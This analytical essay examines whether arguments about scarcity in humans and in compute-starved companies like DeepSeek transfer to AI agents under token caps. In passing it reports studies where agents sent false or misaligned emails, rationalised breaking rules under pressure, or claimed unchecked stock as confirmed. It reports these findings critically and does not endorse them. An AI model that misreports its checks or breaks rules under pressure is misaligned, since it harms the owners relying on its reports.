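"Scarcity" changes meaning between the first two lines. In a person, one body does the thinking, feels the need and suffers from the mistakes, so human shortages tend to occur together. The dieter's brain runs on the food the dieter is refusing, and thinking about lunch leaves less attention for the accounts. In the shop, by contrast, the owner is short of cash while the AI assistant is short of tokens, and the data centre's processors run just as fast whether the shop has £900 or £90,000.

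The evidence from humans is also weaker than its fame suggests. In 2012 Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave people small or large budgets in games. In one game, players fired blueberries at targets. "Poor" players had 30 shots, three per level, and "rich" players had 150, fifteen per level. The poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot, 2.31 against 1.67. When the game allowed borrowing at 100% interest, poor players borrowed 24% of their budget and rich players 2%, and the borrowing lowered the poor players' scores. The researchers concluded that scarcity focuses people on the problem in front of them and makes them neglect what comes later.

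In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir repeated all five of their experiments with roughly 900 to 1,400 people in each. Of the 13 original analyses, nine held up, two came out much weaker and two failed. The longer aiming and the heavy borrowing held up, but mental fatigue, the result closest to the idea of bandwidth, did not. In 2012, poor players had done worse than rich ones on an attention test after the game, but in the repeat they did slightly better.

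Other researchers' experiments have fared worse. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies from papers that cite the 2012 work, each with two and a half times as many participants (*Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*). Only four gave a statistically significant result. Three of those four made people feel short of money and then had them make a decision about money or shopping. O'Donnell and colleagues advise researchers to build on that link and to be wary of the claims about thinking ability or well-being.

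Shah and three co-authors criticized the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023), having already pointed out errors in how it analysed some of their own studies. The auditors fixed those errors in *Correction for O'Donnell et al.* (2022), and doing so barely changed the results. They also withdrew and redid one replication whose materials didn't match the original, and acknowledged that two of the 20 original studies had found no effect. The audit covers only experiments that can be run online, so it provides little evidence about people who really are poor.

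### The blueberries again

In *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026) accept that the blueberry results replicate but dispute what they mean, so this newer criticism bears more directly on AI. They looked at the scores shot by shot. The first shot on a level averaged 2.81 points, the third 1.80 and a rich player's fifteenth only 0.69, presumably because few targets were left by then. Poor players never fired those late, low-scoring shots, so their average was higher. On the first three shots, which both groups could take, poor players did no better than rich ones. The 2012 experiment was too small to settle that comparison, but the 2019 repeat was large enough.

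The borrowing has a similar explanation. Players could borrow only after running out of shots, which happened to poor players on 45% of levels and to rich players on 2%. When they had the choice, rich players always borrowed, while poor players borrowed 69% of the time. Because few rich players faced the choice, Pesch and colleagues ran a new version with 174 people in which both groups could buy insurance equally often. Poor and rich players bought about the same number of good policies, and poor players bought fewer bad ones.

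A shortage can change behaviour by changing the task, without changing how anyone thinks. In a restaurant example from tho Pesch and colleagues, a diner on a tight budget has to add up the prices, while a rich one doesn't. In an eye-tracking study of a similar situation, people with small budgets looked more at the prices and less at a notice about a discount. Shah and colleagues count this as direct evidence of neglect, but tho Pesch and colleagues don't, because the people with small budgets were just as likely to ask for the discount.

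Measuring AI agents by results per token can mislead in the same way. Suppose the shop's assistant reads the most promising quotes first. If it has room to read only two, it saves the owner £60, or £30 per quote. If it has room for nine, it saves £108, or £12 per quote. The assistant limited to two quotes looks two and a half times as efficient, but it is no more skilled and saves the owner £48 less.

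One version of the human analogy does hold, and it doesn't require a special mindset. When money is tight, the assistant must also decide which bills can wait and whether one order rules out another. If that takes 300 of its 500 tokens, 200 are left for checking suppliers. With £90,000 in the bank, it could use nearly all 500 on the suppliers. A scarce environment can thus crowd out other thinking, but only when a compute limit also binds, and a higher token cap would solve the problem without more cash.

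Language models may also have picked up hurried or anxious habits from human writing. That would be a fact about their training, and researchers would have to test models to establish it.

### From a clever laboratory to a clever model

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model roughly as good as the best American models of mid-2024, and it appeared to have needed far less computing power than its rivals. "Scarcity fosters innovation," concluded Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) likewise argued that the restrictions had spurred the innovation they were meant to prevent. Their argument is the first three lines below:

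1. Export controls left DeepSeek with less computing power than its American rivals.
2. DeepSeek found ways to train strong models with less computing power.
3. The shortage drove it to find them.
4. So scarcity makes AI better.

Brookings and Zhang make no claim about how models think or behave under limits. Anyone who adds line 4 to defend a token cap has switched from claims about a company's engineers to claims about its model, and from *B* to *c*.

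Even the first three lines are weaker than they look. DeepSeek was not poor. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 of the best available chips by mid-2022, before the controls began. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng said in 2024, adding that the problem was the bans on chips. The famous $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 model is real, but as CSIS explains, it covers only the final successful run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. One consulting firm put the group's total spending on servers at $1.63 billion. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may be partly due to the chips it had before the controls, which would make early abundance part of the explanation.

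CSIS accepts line 3 "in one sense". Nvidia sold the Chinese market the H800, a version of its leading chip with slower connections to other chips, and many of DeepSeek's methods are well suited to getting around that limit. The shortage plausibly influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on. But every leading AI company was already trying to use computing power more efficiently, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency for years, because a tiny delay can lose a fortune in its kind of trading. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have achieved with more chips. Liang said the restrictions meant that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

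CSIS supports export controls and Brookings is sceptical of them, so each has a policy to defend. CSIS has the better argument on this point, because one company's success can't show that it would have done worse with more compute.

The remaining claim, about research, is that a shortage of one input encourages engineers to economise on that input. This can lead to agents that think *more*, because a company that learns to run a model more cheaply can offer customers more reasoning for the same price. R1 reasons at length, as Hu and colleagues' puzzles showed. A shortage of chips can also affect customers more directly. DeepSeek stopped accepting new users for a while after R1 became popular. The company blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it had probably run out of computing capacity.

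None of this is about how the model behaves. A company could cut its training costs by 90% and still produce an assistant that writes "stock confirmed" without checking the stock.

### From better reasoning to better aims

Suppose that a limit did make an agent reason better. It would be tempting to conclude that the agent would also behave better, and here the word that changes its meaning is "better". The forum post *AI Safety Through Operational Physics*, with its rule that agents must criticise every action first, comes close to this step. One strand of its argument comes to this:

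1. An agent that criticises its plans reasons better about them.
2. Better reasoning reveals which plans would do harm.
3. So the agent avoids harm.

Line 3 follows from the first two only if we also assume that the agent wants to avoid harm. An assistant that cares more about placing orders than about checking them will skip the check when tokens run short, however well it reasons.

Jiang and Tang go further and conclude that strong reasoning speeds up the decline in safety, because capable models write persuasive excuses for breaking rules. They contrast this with cheating in which a model exploits a badly written goal. In their cases, the model understands both the goal and the rule but breaks the rule anyway.

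Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Rule-following did fall most in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro under pressure, but it started from a much higher level. Even under high pressure, they followed more of the rules than any of the three weaker models did under low pressure. In the vending-machine simulation, Li and colleagues found that a model's performance didn't predict how often it sent misaligned emails. They also found no sign that stronger models took particular advantage of weaker ones. Skill and good conduct seem to vary separately in these experiments, so evidence about one can't replace evidence about the other.

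A repaired argument would begin with the agent's aims. If the shop's assistant wants to protect the owner, its remaining failures are mistakes, so anything that improves its reasoning should also improve its conduct. Someone would still have to show that its aims are good, which a test of reasoning can't do.

### From lying agents and hurried laboratories to token caps

Critics of scarcity can make the same kinds of mistake. Jiang and Tang's single category invites one, because a reader could easily take their results as proof that a token cap by itself makes agents break rules. With the other evidence added, the full argument would be:

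1. Agents that are low on stock send more false emails.
2. Laboratories that are short of time cut their safety tests.
3. A token cap is a shortage too.
4. So a token cap makes an assistant more dangerous.

Line 1 is about *r*, line 2 about *B* and line 3 about *c*. Li and colleagues' summary makes these easier to confuse, because it links misconduct to "operational scarcity" and says that low stock *raises* the odds of it. They are more careful when describing their methods, where they call these links observational and make no claim about causes. The scarcity they measured was a shortage of goods to sell, and an agent with empty shelves could think for as long as one with full shelves. Hurried testing leaves faults in the assistant before the shop buys it, and lowering the cap afterwards doesn't add to those faults.

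The experiments that did limit reasoning give the critics only partial support, since their results on conduct were mixed.

Two narrower warnings hold up better, one of which is about carelessness. Li and colleagues' agents seldom checked their facts, and an agent with fewer tokens would probably check even less. A token cap could then produce more false statements without making the agent any less honest, and a trader who acted on one of them would lose as much money as if the agent had lied.

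The other warning is that customers may use the assistant under conditions the developer never tested. If the developer tested it only with 25,000 tokens to think, nobody knows how it behaves with 500. A shorter test programme makes this more likely, because a company with one week for testing will probably try fewer settings than one with three months. In this case the developer's haste and the customer's cap do combine, and the remedy is to test the assistant under the caps that customers use.

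### Is all scarcity the same thing?

An economist might object that the three-way division is a mistake. Robbins (1932), in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, defined economics as the study of behaviour that relates people's ends to "scarce means which have alternative uses". According to Econlib, economists still use that definition. Robbins begins with a man living alone who wants both income and leisure, can't have enough of either, and must divide his time between them. The definition applies when using something for one purpose means giving up another. Robbins writes that manna from heaven might be scarce, but nobody could economise on it if they couldn't trade it or save it for later. The definition does cover the assistant's 500 tokens, because the assistant can use them on one supplier's quote or another's.

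Robbins insists that this definition describes an aspect of all behaviour, not a special kind of behaviour. Growing potatoes and writing philosophy both have an economic side. On that view, separating tokens from cash and test days is like having separate economics for potatoes and philosophy.

The mathematics is on the economist's side. Let *x* be a plan, V(*x*) its value and k(*x*) the amount of the scarce thing that it uses. Whoever is choosing looks for the plan with the highest V(*x*) among those where

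k(x) ≤ b

and *b* is the limit. If V*(*b*) is the best value achievable under that limit, the price of the constraint at the margin is

λ = dV*/db

which is how much one more unit would add. The same formula works for tokens, pounds and days of testing.

Comparing the two shortages is also useful, because the shop's owner needs the comparison to decide where to spend money. Suppose a spare pound spent on heaters returns £1.20. At £10 per million tokens, the same pound buys 100 extra tokens for each of 1,000 orders. If those tokens save an average of 2p per order, the pound returns £20, so the owner should raise the token cap before buying another heater.

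The comparison works because both prices are measured in the owner's profit. That is no longer true once the developer is included. Suppose one more day of testing would save the assistant's developer £2,000 in refunds, cost it £5,000 in delayed sales and save its customers £30,000. If the developer counts only its own money, it skips the extra day, even though its customers would have wanted it. Both sides can use Robbins's definition and the same formula and still disagree, because each is maximising something different.

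This also explains why the economist's view gives little support to the claim that scarcity is good for agents. Like a bounded-optimal agent, anyone who chooses perfectly never gains, by their own standards, from a tighter limit, so λ can't be negative. But an agent's principal might gain. λ measures only what loosening the limit is worth to the agent, so it doesn't show whether the limit helps anyone else. In the earlier example of an assistant that may hide its mistakes, a third unit of thinking was worth 2 to the assistant and −20 to the owner in one case, and 3 to the assistant and +30 to the owner in the other.

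Economists have a large body of theory about agents whose interests differ from their principals'. Arguments about AI go wrong when they borrow the idea that all scarcity is one thing but leave out that theory. Robbins's definition also covers people who choose without deliberating, so it would count a hidden token cap as scarcity. But whether an AI agent knows about the cap matters a great deal for predicting what it will do.

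### When a chain holds

An argument can legitimately run through all three kinds of scarcity if there is evidence for each step. Suppose a critic claims that a shortage of chips will make the shop's assistant reckless. The claim needs three steps:

| Step | Crossing | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short of chips, the assistant's maker halves the token cap | *B* to *c* | The company's settings before and after the shortage |
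| With fewer tokens, the assistant checks fewer suppliers and loses money to fraud | *c* to *r* | The same orders run under both caps |
| With less money in the bank, the assistant takes bigger gambles | *r* to conduct | A simulation that takes money away and leaves the messages unchanged |

A result about poor people or about DeepSeek doesn't fill any of these gaps. Even if the critic is 80% sure of each of the three steps, given that the earlier ones hold, they should be only about 51% sure of the whole chain.

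The size of each effect matters as much as its direction. Suppose the shop gets 500 orders a month, and the lower cap raises the number it sends out unchecked from 50 to 200. If one in a hundred unchecked orders is fraudulent and loses the shop £200, the extra losses average £300 a month. A shop with £900 could cover those losses for about three months, so the last step would soon matter. A shop with £90,000 could cover them for 25 years, so the chain would stop at the second step.

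### A short test

Five questions catch most of these mistakes:

1. Who is short of what, and would they use more if they had it?
2. What is supposed to get better or worse, and by whose standards?
3. How much was there before the cut, and how much is there after it?
4. Is the evidence about the same shortage? If not, what carries the effect across, and has anyone tested that step?
5. What else changed along with the shortage, such as the wording of a message or the choices on offer?

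Suppose the shop owner reasons, "Money is tight, and people are more careful when they have less. If I cut the assistant from 4,000 tokens to 500, it will be more careful with suppliers."

The owner is short of cash, but cutting the assistant's budget from 4,000 tokens would make it short of tokens, and the new cap would probably limit what it can do. "Careful" could mean checking the stock or being honest about whether it checked, and the cap might affect these differently. The evidence is about people with little money, and nothing shows that it applies to a program with few tokens for reasoning. If the owner also writes "we are nearly broke" in the instructions, any change in the assistant's behaviour could come from that sentence instead of the cap.

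The cap does save money, so the owner could drop the theory and defend the cap as a way to cut costs. At £10 per million tokens, using 3,500 fewer on each of 500 orders saves £17.50 a month. Losing one £200 order to a lying supplier would cancel more than eleven months of savings.

The owner could also test this directly by taking 100 old orders, putting lying suppliers into twenty of them, and running them all under both caps with the same instructions. For a fair trial, the owner would count bad orders separately from false reports of having checked. Running each cap once with £900 to spend and once with £90,000, in a simulation that enforces those limits, would show whether cash also matters. The assistant would write at most 900,000 tokens, or £9 worth, in the whole trial.
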